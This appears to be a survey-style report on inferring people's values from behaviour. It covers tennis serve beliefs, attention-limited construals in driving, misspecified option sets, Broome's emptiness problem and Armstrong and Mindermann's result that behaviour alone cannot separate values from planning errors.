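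Sometimes the learner can assume that the demonstrator knows how the environment works. Rawat and Rust mention that chess has a known reward (1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss). A competent player also knows exactly what each move does to the board, so her blunders must come from how she searches for a move or from wrongly predicting her opponent's reply.

### What tennis servers must believe

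In tennis, most of the difficulty comes from the opponent's reply. In *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*, Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2024) assumed that professional servers want to win the service game and asked what they must believe to serve as they do. A server can aim at the receiver's left, right or body. For each direction, he has beliefs about the probability that the serve lands in and the probability that he wins the rally if it does.

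If a server mixes his three directions well, each should give him the same chance of winning, because otherwise he would gain by using the best one more often. Anderson and colleagues found that the chances differed. By their estimates, Nadal won 71% of his service games against Djokovic and could have won 92% by choosing directions better, if Djokovic did not adapt.

To explain this, they fitted three models, in which the server plans to the end of the game, to the end of the point, or only for the current serve. The models fit one set of probabilities to both the servers' choices and the results, so the inferred beliefs are a compromise between the two. The table shows the percentage of service games won for four of the ten pairings.

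| Server and receiver | Games actually won | Implied by beliefs, if he plans the whole game | Implied by beliefs, if he plans one point | Possible with accurate beliefs, planning one point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nadal to Federer | 79 | 64 | 81 | 88 |
| Nadal to Djokovic | 71 | 65 | 71 | 92 |
| Murray to Djokovic | 72 | 58 | 72 | 86 |
| Djokovic to Nadal | 83 | 80 | 85 | 93 |

Knowing a player's goal is not enough to infer his beliefs, because the inferred beliefs also depend on how far ahead we assume he plans. Past results help to choose between these assumptions, since a professional has good evidence of how often he wins. If Murray planned whole games, his serves would make sense only if he expected to win 58% of those games. Of the ten pairings, planning one point at a time fitted best for four, planning one serve at a time for three, and planning whole games for only one, Djokovic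 serving to Nadal. For the other two, a flexible description of the choices that assumed nothing about planning did better than all three models.

Anderson and colleagues blame the losses mainly on false beliefs rather than an inability to optimise. The last column supports them, since a server with accurate beliefs could get nearly all of the possible gain by planning one point at a time. But in all three models the server picks the direction he thinks best, apart from small random influences. A server who varies his serves out of habit, or because a coach told him to be unpredictable, could make the same choices without any false belief about his chances. And if he saves his best serve for a crucial point later in the match, the model's goal is too narrow, and his restraint will look like a false belief.

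Researchers also disagree about whether there is an error to explain. *Expertise, gender, and equilibrium play* (Gauriot, Page and Wooders, 2023) examined nearly half a million serves and found that men's win rates fit the theory very closely. Anderson and colleagues argue that their own test is more sensitive because it covers the whole service game, where small advantages add up. For example, increasing a server's share of points won from 50% to 55% increases their share of games won from 50% to 62.3%.

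Small estimation errors add up in the same way. The strategy that is predicted to give Nadal 92% uses whichever direction has the best estimated record, and that record will be partly luck. Suppose his 707 second serves to Djokovic were spread evenly over three directions and the two sides of the court, and all the directions were equally good. On each side, the best-looking direction would then seem about 4 percentage points better than it is. Anderson and colleagues test their strategies against random variations of the estimates, but these variations centre on the same estimates, so the luck remains. The true gains are probably smaller than the published ones, though this calculation, which is not in the paper, doesn't show by how much.

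Match records also leave out where the server was aiming. *Stated, Realized, and Optimal Aiming Strategies for the Tennis Serve*, a 2026 experiment with college players, recorded each player's intended targets, estimated how accurately the player could hit them, and calculated the best target for that level of accuracy.

 

The aiming study found that players named targets that were too aggressive for their accuracy, but their serves tended to land inward of those targets, much closer to the best targets. The study attributes this to players not fully pursuing the targets they named, but they may instead have pursued them and consistently missed inward, which happened to help. An observer who relied on the stated targets would conclude that the players overrate their accuracy, while one who saw only where the serves landed would conclude that they have good judgement.

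## Attention limits: a bias that is also a construal

A tennis server may misjudge his chances with a shot he has thought about for years, but people also make mistakes because they never considered something in plain sight. Banerjee and colleagues give the example of a driver who wants to overtake on a motorway. She needs to keep track of the car in front and any car in the overtaking lane, but she can ignore one parked at the roadside. If she forgets about the car in the overtaking lane, she may pull out in front of it. Her picture of the road then lacks a car, much as the coffee drinker's picture of the courtyard lacked doors. But the car is missing because of how she directed her attention, which looks like part of how she decides.

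### The smallest picture that works

The theory behind this example is value-guided construal, which comes from *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, published in *Nature* in 2022. It holds that people choose what to leave out by weighing how good a plan the simplified picture gives them against the effort of keeping more in mind:

value of a construal c = U(π_c) − C(c)

Here π_c is the best plan for someone who believes the simplified picture c. U(π_c) is how well that plan turns out in the real world, and C(c) is the number of things in the picture. For example, someone planning to drag a coffee table across a room might leave the couch out of her picture. Her plan works in the picture, but if she backs into the real couch while following it, the collision lowers U(π_c).

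A simplified example, which is not in the paper, shows the trade-off. A woman crosses a room that contains a table, a chair and a plant, and each step has a reward of −1. The table blocks her way. In the basic model she never revises her plan, so if she leaves the table out of her construal she pushes against it forever, for a total discounted reward of −100 at the paper's discount factor of 0.99. If she leaves out the chair, she bumps into it half the time and loses a step. Leaving out the plant makes no difference because it is out of her way.

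| What she takes into account | Cost of walking | Effort | Value of the construal |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 100 | 0 | −100 |
| the table | 12.5 | 1 | −13.5 |
| the table and the chair | 12 | 2 | −14 |
| the table, the chair and the plant | 12 | 3 | −15 |

She does best by planning with the table alone. She will sometimes walk into a chair she can see, but the theory doesn't count this as a mistake, because the effort of planning around the chair outweighs the harm of an occasional bump. The theory also allows for noise in her choice of picture, in the same form as Boltzmann rationality. At the noise level the researchers set in advance, she would leave the chair out more than 99% of the time.

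In a test of the theory, 161 people steered a dot through twelve mazes, each with seven obstacles in full view. After each maze, they rated how aware they had been of every obstacle. They gave higher ratings to the obstacles that, according to the theory, a planner should include. The result held when the obstacles vanished after the first move, so that people had to plan the whole route beforehand.

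People might simply remember the obstacles they looked at or passed. To test this, the researchers designed mazes in which some obstacles strongly affected the choice of route but lay far from the best one. They then asked participants which of two places had held an obstacle. One control group looked at the same patterns for the same length of time while watching for a red dot. Another followed a trail of crumbs along routes that earlier participants had taken. The theory still predicted the planners' memories after the researchers adjusted for both groups' answers. In a further version, each obstacle stayed hidden until the participant moved the mouse over it, and people mostly uncovered the relevant ones.

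These results support the theory but don't show that people work out the best picture. The researchers compared it with ten other predictors, including one based on the idea that people keep the full maze in mind and notice only the obstacles they meet while searching through routes. Value-guided construal was one of the two most important predictors on all nine measures, but on some of them another predictor mattered more. The researchers also say that they are not describing the mental process. Their program finds the best picture by solving each maze 128 times, once for every subset of the seven obstacles, and a person who did that would save no effort.

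Some of what enters the picture seems to have little to do with its value. *How attention simplifies mental representations for planning* (da Silva Castanheira, He and colleagues, 2026) reports a reanalysis of the maze data and a new experiment with eye tracking. Participants who were aware of one obstacle tended to be aware of its nearest neighbours too, whether or not those neighbours mattered, and less aware of distant ones. The effect remained after the researchers allowed for the theory's predictions, and it was much stronger in some people than in others. Attention seems to spread like a spotlight, bringing irrelevant obstacles into the picture because they are next to relevant ones.

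### A driver who ignores ice

Banerjee and colleagues turned the theory round. Given a person's actions, they asked what she tends to ignore. They kept the value of a construal and added a bias for each type of object:

P(construal) is proportional to exp( value of the construal + Σ λ × number of objects of that type in it )

A driver with a negative λ for ice tends to leave ice out of her construal, and one with a positive λ tends to include it. The paper suggests that someone who learned to drive in North Dakota would have a higher λ for ice than someone from southern California.

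The paper's first tests use a small grid. The driver gains 100 for reaching her goal, loses 10 for hitting a traffic cone, and loses 100 for hitting a parked car, which also ends the drive. Ice carries no penalty, but 40% of the time it makes the car slip sideways. A rough calculation, not in the paper, shows what λ does. Suppose that going round an icy square loses her about 2, and that she is already keeping track of the cones and cars. Noticing ice between two cones gains her 0.4 × 10 − 2 = 2. Noticing ice between two parked cars gains her 0.4 × 200 − 2 = 78, because a crash also loses her the 100 for reaching the goal. Each object in the picture takes 1 unit of effort, so the gain has to exceed 1 − λ for her to be more likely than not to notice the ice.

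| Bias against noticing ice | Gain needed | Ice between cones (gain 2) | Ice between parked cars (gain 78) |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (λ = 0) | 1 | goes round | goes round |
| moderate (λ = −10) | 11 | drives over it | goes round |
| strong (λ = −100) | 101 | drives over it | drives over it |

This matches the paper's illustration, in which the moderately biased driver crosses one patch of ice and avoids another, while the strongly biased driver crosses both and risks hitting the parked cars.

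The learner in this work already knows the reward function and the dynamics, and it infers only the biases. For each possible picture, it calculates how probable the observed route would be for someone planning with that picture. It multiplies this by the probability that a driver with a given λ would form the picture, and adds up the results:

P(route | λ) = Σ P(route | construal) × P(construal | λ)

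The learner then searches for the λ that makes the observed routes most probable. Banerjee and colleagues simulated 1,000 drivers with biases between −50 and 50 and gave the learner 125 drives by each, spread over 25 road layouts. It recovered the biases for ice and cones well, but the bias for parked cars less well. Hitting a parked car is penalised so heavily that a driver notices one in her path even if her bias against it is −50. She then drives like someone without the bias, so the learner can infer little about it from her routes. The learner therefore finds out least about inattention to the most dangerous objects, although the missing information would change few of its predictions in these scenes.

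### Could a reward for ice explain it?

A standard learner would assume that the driver sees everything and look for a reward that makes her route sensible, such as a liking for ice. Banerjee and colleagues tested this in one layout with 100 drives by a simulated driver whose λ for ice was −10. They made the standard learner's task easier by giving it the true reward function. They also let it add a bonus for driving on ice between cones and adjust the discount factor and two kinds of randomness.

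The best fit was poor. The real driver used two icy squares between cones about equally often, while the fitted driver used the first and largely avoided the second. The fitted driver also moved more erratically and sometimes missed the goal. One probable reason is that a bonus has to outweigh the risk of slipping, which varies from square to square, so a bonus that is right for one patch is wrong for another. A driver who doesn't consider the ice needs no bonus to cross it.

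The researchers looked for a layout in which the standard approach would fail, so the test shows that it can fail but doesn't measure how often. The bonuses were also few and simple. A reward function with a separate value for every move in every square could fit the drives much more closely, though it would be of little use on another road.

Banerjee and colleagues then moved to a realistic simulator. They chose ten scenes that Waymo, the self-driving car company, had recorded on real roads, in which the driver has to yield, merge or change lanes. A neural network that had already learned to drive played the driver, but it received information about only one other vehicle at a time. Three biases determined which vehicle this was likely to be, based on how far the vehicle lay from the driver's heading, how much its direction of travel differed from hers, and whether it was closing in on her.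 The learner recovered these biases for 215 simulated drivers from 80 nine-second drives each. These 12 minutes of driving per driver were about the least that the method needed.

All of these drivers behaved exactly as the learner's model assumed, and each kept the same construal for a whole drive. A real driver would revise hers if a child stepped into the road. Banerjee and colleagues list both points as limitations, along with the assumption that the reward function is known, and call testing on human drivers an important next step.

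### The wrong list of options

The shopper who buys the expensive peanuts because she never sees the cheaper packet overlooks an option, whereas the driver overlooks a fact about what her actions will do. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (Krishnamurthy, 2025) explains the rule economists use to infer preferences from purchases: if a buyer picks one bundle when she could have had another for less, she must value the first at least as highly. This follows only if she considered the other bundle.

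Freedman and colleagues classify the learner's mistakes about a person's options in two ways. The first is whether the learner's list leaves out options she considered, adds options she did not consider, or both. The second is whether the best option across both lists is one she considered (the A classes) or one that appears only on the learner's list (the B classes). They exclude cases in which she picks something missing from the learner's list, because her choice would reveal that the list was wrong. This leaves five classes: A1, A2, A3, B2 and B3.

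The table illustrates each class with a small example that is not in the paper. A shop sells a large, a medium and a small packet of peanuts at the same price. The shopper wants as many peanuts as possible, so the packets are worth 3, 2 and 1 to her, and she buys the best one she has noticed. The learner starts by assigning equal probability to this goal and to wanting a small snack, which would make the packets worth 1, 2 and 3. It uses the Boltzmann formula with β = 1. The last column gives results from Freedman and colleagues' simulations, in which a robot learned from a person's routes across grids with patches of lava. Regret is the reward the robot lost by having the wrong list, so a negative figure means the wrong list helped.

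| Class | Packets she noticed | Packets the learner lists | She buys | Learner's confidence that she wants many (with the right list) | Average regret in the simulations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | all three | large, medium | large | 73% (88%) | 0.04 |
| A2 | large, medium | all three | large | 88% (73%) | −0.04 |
| A3 | large, small | large, medium | large | 73% (88%) | −0.001 |
| B2 | medium, small | all three | medium | 50% (73%) | 0.228 |
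| B3 | medium, small | large, medium | medium | 27% (73%) | 2.059 |

If she noticed the best option, the error does little harm. Freedman and colleagues prove that the expected regret is exactly zero if the person would pick the same option from either list and the learner is as likely to have the longer list as the shorter one. Every mistake is then matched by one with the lists swapped, and the loss in one equals the gain in the other. In the first two rows of the table, the learner's confidence is 15 points too low in one case and 15 points too high in the other. Whether confidence rises or falls depends on the options, however. In the simulations, extra options made the learner less sure on average.

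If she missed the best option, she chose the best of those she noticed, and the learner wrongly infers that she rejected something better. In class B2, the learner's list still includes something worse than what she bought, so the learner infers less than it could. In class B3, her purchase may be the worst thing on the learner's list. The learner then infers the opposite of what she wants, and five identical purchases would make it more than 99% sure. Typical regret was zero even in class B3, since most errors did not change the robot's route. The average was high because a few errors caused very large regret, up to 24.7.

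Freedman and colleagues also simulated a more realistic bias, in which a person considers only routes that end at the goal because she thinks of a goal as the place to stop. In one grid, every such route crosses lava. The robot assumes she could have avoided the lava by never reaching the goal, so it underestimates how much she minds lava. This one wrong assumption about her options produced a regret of 0.666.

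They suggest that a learner should err towards a long list of options. This makes class A2 more likely and turns B3 errors into B2 errors, which are about a ninth as severe on average. The advice suits attention limits fairly well, although this argument is the report's own. If people usually notice what matters, as value-guided construal implies, a learner that lists everything in sight will mostly make A2 errors. When a bias hides the best option, the learner will make B2 errors. The advice fails for a person who noticed only one option, like the shopper with the flashy packet. Her purchase is no evidence of what she likes, but each option the learner adds to its list makes the purchase look like evidence.

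### Missing from the picture, or left out by the decision

In the notation used so far, π = D(R, M), and the learner can be wrong about M and about D. With limited attention, M itself results from a choice. If W is everything in sight and A is how a person allocates attention, then M = A(R, W). A learner can treat A as the source of the person's picture, which makes an overlooked car a concept mismatch, or as the first stage of D, which makes the same car evidence of rationality misspecification.

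The realistic simulator gives the clearest support for the first reading. In one motorway scene, the network drove almost as well when it could see only the vehicle it had to pass as when it could see all of them. When it could see only a vehicle behind it, which had no bearing on its plan, it drove straight for its goal and crashed. The researchers changed only which vehicles it could see, not the network or its reward. Freedman and colleagues' shopper is similar. She picks the best of the packets she noticed, so a learner that knew which ones she noticed would need no other model of how she chooses.

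Supporters of the second reading can point out that the driver could see the whole road. Her λ describes a tendency in how she selects, and it stays the same from one road to the next. Krishnamurthy also treats observation as deliberate. In one chapter, he considers an agent that chooses both what to observe and how to act, and asks how an analyst could tell from its decisions that both choices serve one utility function.

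*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (2026) puts a similar limit in the decision model. It infers a reward function together with how far ahead a person plans, which can vary by situation. Someone who plans two squares ahead will drive towards ice three squares away, just as someone whose mental map omits the ice would. Under both this approach and that of Banerjee and colleagues, the same route could count as short-sighted planning or as an omission from the map.

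### Does the label change the inference?

Calling an attention limit a bias or a construal makes no difference to the calculation. The learner sums over possible pictures either way, as the joint learner does in the notched maze. *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design* (Dubey, Rubavicius and colleagues, 2026) simulates planners who pay to uncover numbers on a branching tree and then choose a path through it. The learner uses a single application of Bayes' rule to infer both how many levels ahead a planner looks, which is part of deciding, and how many of the uncovered numbers she can remember, which is part of her picture. The choice of tree mattered more than which kind of limit was being inferred, and no single tree was best for every inference.

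But each label suggests an assumption about whether the missing object depends on what the person wants, and this assumption does change the result. Another rough calculation, not in any of the papers, shows how. A driver crosses ice between two cones. The learner has to infer whether she minds hitting a cone a little (a penalty of 10) or a lot (a penalty of 100).

Suppose the learner treats the missing ice as a gap in her concepts, with a 50% chance that she has the concept whatever her values. However much she minds hitting cones, she goes round the ice if she knows about it and drives over it if she doesn't, so her route is no evidence of how much she minds. Now suppose the learner treats the ice as something she left out to save effort, with λ at −10, so that noticing it has to gain her 11. If she minds hitting cones a little, noticing the ice gains her 2, and she almost always drives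 over it. If she minds a lot, noticing it gains her 38, and she almost always goes round. Driving over the ice is now nearly conclusive evidence that she does not much mind hitting cones.

The second learner has an advantage only if it is right about λ. A driver with a λ of −100 would cross the ice in both cases, so a learner that does not know her bias should not draw a conclusion until it has seen drives in which the stakes differ.

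### Does it change the prediction for a new scene?

Suppose the same driver comes to a patch of ice between two parked cars. A learner that has inferred she lacks a concept of ice predicts she will drive over it and perhaps crash. A learner that has inferred she saves effort, with λ at −10, predicts she will go around it. An automatic braking system would need the correct prediction.

An omission can also persist because people avoid the effort of switching pictures, as Ho and colleagues found in two experiments with 377 and 294 people. A driver who has spent an hour on dry roads may therefore still have a picture without ice when she reaches the first frozen bend. She will behave there like someone who has never heard of ice, even though the stakes now justify looking for it. Banerjee and colleagues' model would miss this because their driver picks a new picture at the start of every drive.

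The spotlight effect leads to a different prediction. If there is a warning cone next to the ice, a driver watching the cone may well notice the ice too. This prediction does not follow from the value of the ice or from what the driver knows about it. It extends the maze results to a road, where nobody has yet tested it.

### Does it change the remedy?

Someone who does not know that ice is slippery needs to learn it once. The driver who ignores ice already knows this, so telling her would not help. She needs a sign just before the bend, or fewer other things to watch. Putting the two packets side by side on the shelf would help the shopper, but not a buyer who has looked at every option and does not understand them. For people stuck in an old picture, the psychologists' society SPSP has published advice from the team that ran the switching experiments, who say that when a problem seems impossible,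 it is often worth making the effort to see it differently.

The learner's remedy also differs. If attention is the problem, the learner can ask the person which options she considered, as Freedman and colleagues recommend for future systems, or estimate her biases from many scenes. If she lacks a concept, a list of what she looked at may mislead the learner, since she may have stared at the ice without knowing what it was.

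These differences suggest a test, original to this report, which is to raise the stakes and see whether the person starts to notice. The shopper who would find the cheaper packet if peanuts cost a hundred times as much was saving effort. The woman in the courtyard would presumably still walk past the doors if the bakery's coffee were twice as good, because she has no reason to think there is anything to look for.

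The test is less clear for a driver from southern California who ignores ice. To judge whether ice is worth including in her picture of the road, she would first have to include it and work out how it affects her plan. She avoids this by relying on a habit formed over years of driving on roads where ice almost never mattered. When she moves to North Dakota, her low λ amounts to an outdated belief about how often roads freeze, although she would answer correctly if asked about North Dakota winters. Higher stakes might not make her look for ice, because she has learned not to. She can correct the belief in a moment by reading a weather report, but she will probably need several weeks of winter driving to develop the habit of looking for ice.

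## Why behaviour alone cannot separate the errors

An observer has to change something and watch the Californian driver again to find out whether she has a false belief about icy roads or a habit of not looking for ice. Two arguments, one from philosophy and one from computer science, suggest that even a learner that knew what she would do on every road, in every season and after every weather report could not work out where she goes wrong. John Broome, in his 1991 book *Weighing Goods*, considers what follows if we assume that a person decides rationally but are free to redescribe her options. Armstrong and Mindermann keep the options fixed and vary the decision model. In both cases, whatever the person does, some explanation fits it.

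### Maurice's holidays

Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, retells Broome's example of Maurice, who chooses between pairs of holidays. He chooses Rome over mountaineering, staying at home over Rome, and mountaineering over staying at home. These circular preferences violate transitivity, the rule that someone who prefers a to b and b to c should also prefer a to c.

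Maurice denies that he is confused. He worries that staying home instead of climbing would make him look like a coward, but he has no such worry about turning down Rome. So he sees "home when I could have gone to Rome" and "home when I could have climbed" as different options. He ranks home instead of Rome first, followed by Rome, mountaineering, and home instead of climbing, which is not a circular ranking.

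An observer who lists only three holidays has made a concept mismatch. A simple calculation, which is not in the paper, shows the effect. Suppose a learner assumes Boltzmann rationality and sees Maurice make the same three choices repeatedly. The learner cannot raise the predicted probability of one choice without lowering that of another. It fits his choices best by valuing all three holidays equally, which gives each choice a probability of 50%. It therefore models Maurice as choosing at random, although he always makes the same choices. A learner that lists four options can predict all his choices almost perfectly.

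Broome saw a danger in rescuing Maurice this way. If we may split one option in two whenever a person's choices look inconsistent, we can describe every holiday together with the one that Maurice turned down. This gives six options, such as "Rome instead of climbing" and "climbing instead of Rome", and each appears in only one of his three choices. Transitivity only constrains choices that share an option, so it no longer applies. All eight possible patterns of choice pass the test, including both circles. Ten holidays would give 45 pairs and 90 options, still with no option appearing twice. Broome calls this the emptiness problem, because transitivity then places no constraint on anyone's choices.

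### Which differences may count

Broome proposes two ways to limit how finely we divide outcomes. We can treat two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Or we can allow any distinction, but require a person to be indifferent between two outcomes when nothing justifies a preference. Under either rule, Maurice's circular preferences are irrational if fear of looking like a coward is no reason to prefer one stay at home to another.

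Other circular preferences are easier to excuse. The economist Amartya Sen imagined a guest whose host offers her two pieces of fruit and keeps the one she leaves. The guest takes a big apple over an orange and an orange over a small apple, but politely takes the small apple over the big one. Almost anyone would agree that taking the big apple is a different act when it leaves the host the small apple than when it leaves the host the orange. Few people would say that the day of the week makes the same kind of difference for a guest who ranks the fruit differently on Tuesdays and can give no reason.

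Broome aimed the argument at followers of David Hume, who held that no preference is contrary to reason, not even preferring the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of one's finger. *Can a Humean be moderate?* (2009), a chapter first published in 1993, distinguishes extreme Humeans, who place no rational limits on preferences, from moderate ones, who hold that some combinations of preferences are irrational. Broome argues that the moderate position fails. Moderates need a rule against splitting options for their consistency requirements to have any force, but either of Broome's rules implies that particular preferences are irrational, which a Humean cannot accept.

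Mamou disagrees about the collapse. In his view, standard decision theory assumes that the description of the options captures everything the person cares about, so it cannot be used to judge whether a description is legitimate, and finding the right one requires a separate theory. The philosopher Dreier would ask Maurice whether he cares about the relation between staying at home and the mountain he turned down, and would count him as rational if he does. Dreier's test is whether Maurice would prefer "home instead of Rome" to mountaineering, a choice nobody could ever offer him.

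These philosophers disagree about rationality, but none of them derives the list of options from the choices alone, and a learner cannot either. The list also affects what a helpful learner should do. In this report's own extension of the example, a travel agent books for Maurice when all three holidays are available. If his fear of cowardice is a real reason, staying at home is the worst option, so the agent should book Rome. If the fear is a weakness he would be better off without, home ranks first by his other two choices, so the agent should book nothing.

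### The principle of charity

The idea of assuming rationality and adjusting everything else has a precedent in the philosophy of language. In 1973, Donald Davidson asked how an interpreter could make sense of a stranger with no dictionary and no knowledge of her mind. Suppose she says something on a dry day that the interpreter would translate as "it is raining". She may be wrong about the weather, or her words may mean something else. The interpreter cannot work out either her beliefs or her meaning without assuming something about the other.

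The usual response to this problem is the principle of charity, which Neil Wilson named in the late 1950s. The interpreter assumes that the stranger is rational and mostly right, unless something forces a different reading. For a learner that infers values, this means assuming that D is rational and M is close to the truth.

Charity about D makes sense of Maurice. Charity about M goes wrong with the coffee drinker, because it means assuming she knows about the unlocked doors, and if she is also rational, she must prefer fast food. Richard Grandy's principle of humanity, also from 1973, does better here. On this principle, the interpreter attributes to people the attitudes he would have in their circumstances, including ordinary ignorance of a door he had no reason to try. The interpreter chooses between these principles before reading the record, and that choice determines whether he concludes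 that the coffee drinker likes the bakery.

### Any values fit, with the right planner

Armstrong and Mindermann assume the learner knows all the situations, all the actions and how the environment works. It also knows the person's policy, meaning what she would do in every situation, so it can learn nothing more by watching her. It has to split this policy into a reward function and a planner. A planner and a reward function are compatible with her behaviour if applying the planner to the reward function produces exactly her policy.

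One theorem states that for every policy and every reward function, there is a planner that produces that policy from that reward function. The proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces the given policy.

The theorem allows that the dieter loves the café, loves doughnuts or wants to starve, because in each case her planner might be the rule "walk to the doughnut shop whatever you want". These explanations are implausible, so Armstrong and Mindermann look at which planner-reward pairs a sensible learner might consider. They identify three pairs, which they call degenerate, that are easy to construct from any policy, and a fourth that reverses the true pair. The table applies all four to the dieter, assuming she actually prefers the café but gives in to temptation.

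| Planner | Reward function | What it implies about her | What a helper who believed it would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: produces her behaviour whatever the rewards | 0 for everything | she wants nothing | anything, since nothing matters to her |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she does in each situation, 0 for anything else | she wants exactly what she does, and never makes a mistake | hand her the doughnut |
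| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | everything she does is a mistake | stop her at every step |
| Opposite of the true planner | the true rewards with the sign reversed | she likes the café least, and her planner pursues the reverse of what she values | keep her away from the café |

The last row fits her behaviour because two sign reversals cancel. The planner −p treats every reward function as though its sign were reversed, so −p(R) = p(−R). If p and R are her true planner and reward function, then −p applied to −R gives p(−(−R)) = p(R), which is the behaviour she shows.

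The opposite pair also explains a result that Armstrong and Mindermann take from earlier work by Everitt and colleagues. Whatever plan a robot follows on her behalf, some reward function compatible with her behaviour makes that plan fall short of the best one by at least half as much as the worst plan does. Suppose that under some reward function R the best plan earns 100 and the worst earns 0. A plan that earns 80 falls 20 short under R. Under −R it earns −80 and the best plan earns 0, so it falls 80 short. The two shortfalls always add up to 100, so one of them is at least 50.

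### Why preferring the simplest explanation does not help

Scientists face the same problem whenever many theories fit the data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that describes something. They argue in two steps that preferring the simplest theory fails here.

Running the planner of any compatible pair on its reward function produces the policy, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy. Each of the three degenerate pairs consists of the policy plus a few lines of code, such as "give 1 if this is what she does, otherwise 0", so all three are about as simple as a compatible pair can be.

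Suppose, for illustration, that the shortest description of a person's behaviour takes 1,000,000 bits, that turning it into a degenerate pair takes another 100, and that an accurate account of what she wants and where she goes wrong takes 1,001,000 in total. A learner that prefers simplicity halves an account's initial probability for each extra bit, so it starts out treating the accurate account as 2⁹⁰⁰ times less likely than the degenerate pair. Both fit her behaviour perfectly, so observing more of it will not narrow the gap.

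Armstrong and Mindermann cannot prove that the honest account of a person's values and mistakes is longer than the degenerate ones, so they offer this as a conjecture with supporting evidence. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. An honest account would have to specify the size of each such bias. It would also have to settle questions on which judges differ. Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. People also disagree about the rational answer to the Allais paradox, a well-known puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that splitting a policy into values and mistakes adds information about whoever does the splitting.

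The opposite pair does not depend on this conjecture. It differs from the true account by only two minus signs, so the two are equally simple however long they are, and a learner relying on simplicity could never determine whether the dieter loves the café or hates it.

Armstrong and Mindermann concede that the length of a program depends on the programming language, and that in some languages the honest account is the shortest. They say that what makes a language reasonable is an open question. But choosing a language to make the honest account shortest would require already knowing that account. Counting a program's running time, which they also consider, does not remove the problem. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be equally complex would exclude the three degenerate pairs, but not a pair that uses the indifferent planner in half of all situations and the greedy one in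 the rest.

### Normative assumptions

A more practical objection is that nobody builds a learner that considers every conceivable planner. Most learners allow only Boltzmann rationality or a short list of biases, so they never consider an anti-greedy dieter. Armstrong and Mindermann would agree, but they call such restrictions normative assumptions, meaning assumptions about the reward function or the planner that the learner cannot get from observation. They compare this to Hume's point that claims about what ought to be do not follow from claims about what is. People often agree about who is behaving irrationally, so they must already share some normative assumptions.

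This report argues that a weak assumption about rationality excludes some of these pairs but not all of them. Suppose we assume only that people do better, by their own standards, than they would by acting at random. This excludes the indifferent pair, in which no action is better than any other, and the anti-greedy pair. It also excludes the opposite pair if the honest account satisfies the assumption. It doesn't exclude the greedy pair, since a person who wants exactly what she does always succeeds.

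To exclude the greedy pair as well, we have to say that some things are not reasonable to want, as Broome's rules do. Suppose we treat each pair of holidays that Maurice faces as a separate situation and give a reward of 1 to whichever holiday he picks. This produces the greedy pair, and it also splits his options as finely as possible. Redescribing the options without limit is therefore equivalent to choosing reward functions without limit, and we need a judgement about which wants make sense to constrain either one.

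### Counting the unknowns

Economists reach a similar conclusion by counting. Rawat and Rust assume that people maximise expected reward, which fixes D, and ask whether their choices then determine everything else. In their general formula, S is the number of situations and A is the number of actions.

| Quantity | Formula | With 3 situations and 2 actions |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor | 1 | 1 |
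| Rewards | S × (A − 1) | 3 |
| Believed probabilities of each next situation | S × S × A | 18 |
| Total unknown | | 22 |
| Observed choice probabilities | S × (A − 1) | 3 |

Each observed probability gives one equation, so there are 3 equations for 22 unknowns. The survey states that there will generally be "more equations than unknowns", which is backwards. The count does support its conclusion that behaviour only partly determines the unknowns.

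The count of 22 is also slightly too high. The three probabilities for each action must add up to 1, so only 12 of the 18 probabilities are free, and the total falls to 16. But the formula includes only three of the six rewards, as though the reward for one action in each situation were already known. Including all six brings the total to 19. In every case, the unknowns outnumber the equations by at least five to one.

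Even with the decision model fixed in advance, most of the unknowns are beliefs, and they increasingly outnumber the observed probabilities as the problem grows. With ten situations and two actions, there are 180 free beliefs and only 10 observed probabilities.

Rawat and Rust also mention a trivial solution that always fits, which sets the reward for each action to the logarithm of the probability that the person takes it. If she eats the doughnut 73% of the time, the reward is −0.31 for eating it and −1.31 for walking on, and the Boltzmann formula then returns 73%. This solution gives future rewards no weight, so she does everything for its own sake. It is the greedy pair adapted to a person whose choices involve chance.

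Economists use assumptions to reduce the number of unknowns. One is rational expectations, which means that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. This removes all the unknown beliefs and rules out concept mismatch about the dynamics. If the discount factor and the reward for one reference action in each situation are also known, the 3 equations determine the 3 remaining rewards exactly. If the reference reward is wrong, the model will still fit perfectly, but its rewards will be wrong and its predictions for new conditions may be too.

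### Where the false beliefs went

Armstrong and Mindermann list false beliefs among the limits of human planning, along with forgetfulness and planning too few steps ahead. Their planner therefore covers both D and M, which treats the two errors as one problem. As stated, the theorem shows that behaviour cannot separate values from everything else, but it leaves open whether behaviour could separate the two errors from each other.

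The same proof extends to beliefs, although the paper does not include this step. Any reward function and any picture of the situation fit the observed behaviour if the person's way of deciding ignores both and simply produces that behaviour. So behaviour places no limit on what the person believes, even if we know what she wants.

The reverse does not quite hold. As the arrow-key example showed, false beliefs can explain any behaviour directed at one known goal, but they cannot explain careless behaviour across several goals if the beliefs stay the same. An unrestricted decision model can explain both, because it can use a different rule for each goal. A learner that explains mistakes by stable false beliefs can therefore find out that it is wrong, which a learner that allows any decision model cannot do. This is a practical reason to keep the two errors apart, even though behaviour alone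 never makes this necessary.

### Values that the learner cannot express

In Armstrong and Mindermann's setting, a reward function can assign any number between −1 and 1 to each action in each known situation. This allows far more reward functions than the robot arm's three features do. If the robot's record shows where a person stood, these reward functions include "keep the cup away from her body", which was not among the robot's hypotheses.

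If the record does not show where she stood, no reward function in the candidate set expresses what she wants. The theorem still applies to the set. Each reward function fits her behaviour when paired with a suitable planner, but none is right. Normative assumptions can help a learner choose between candidates, but they cannot add a missing one. The same problem arises with the driver who takes the scenic road. The theorem covers uncertainty about values the learner can describe, so a missing concept is a further problem.

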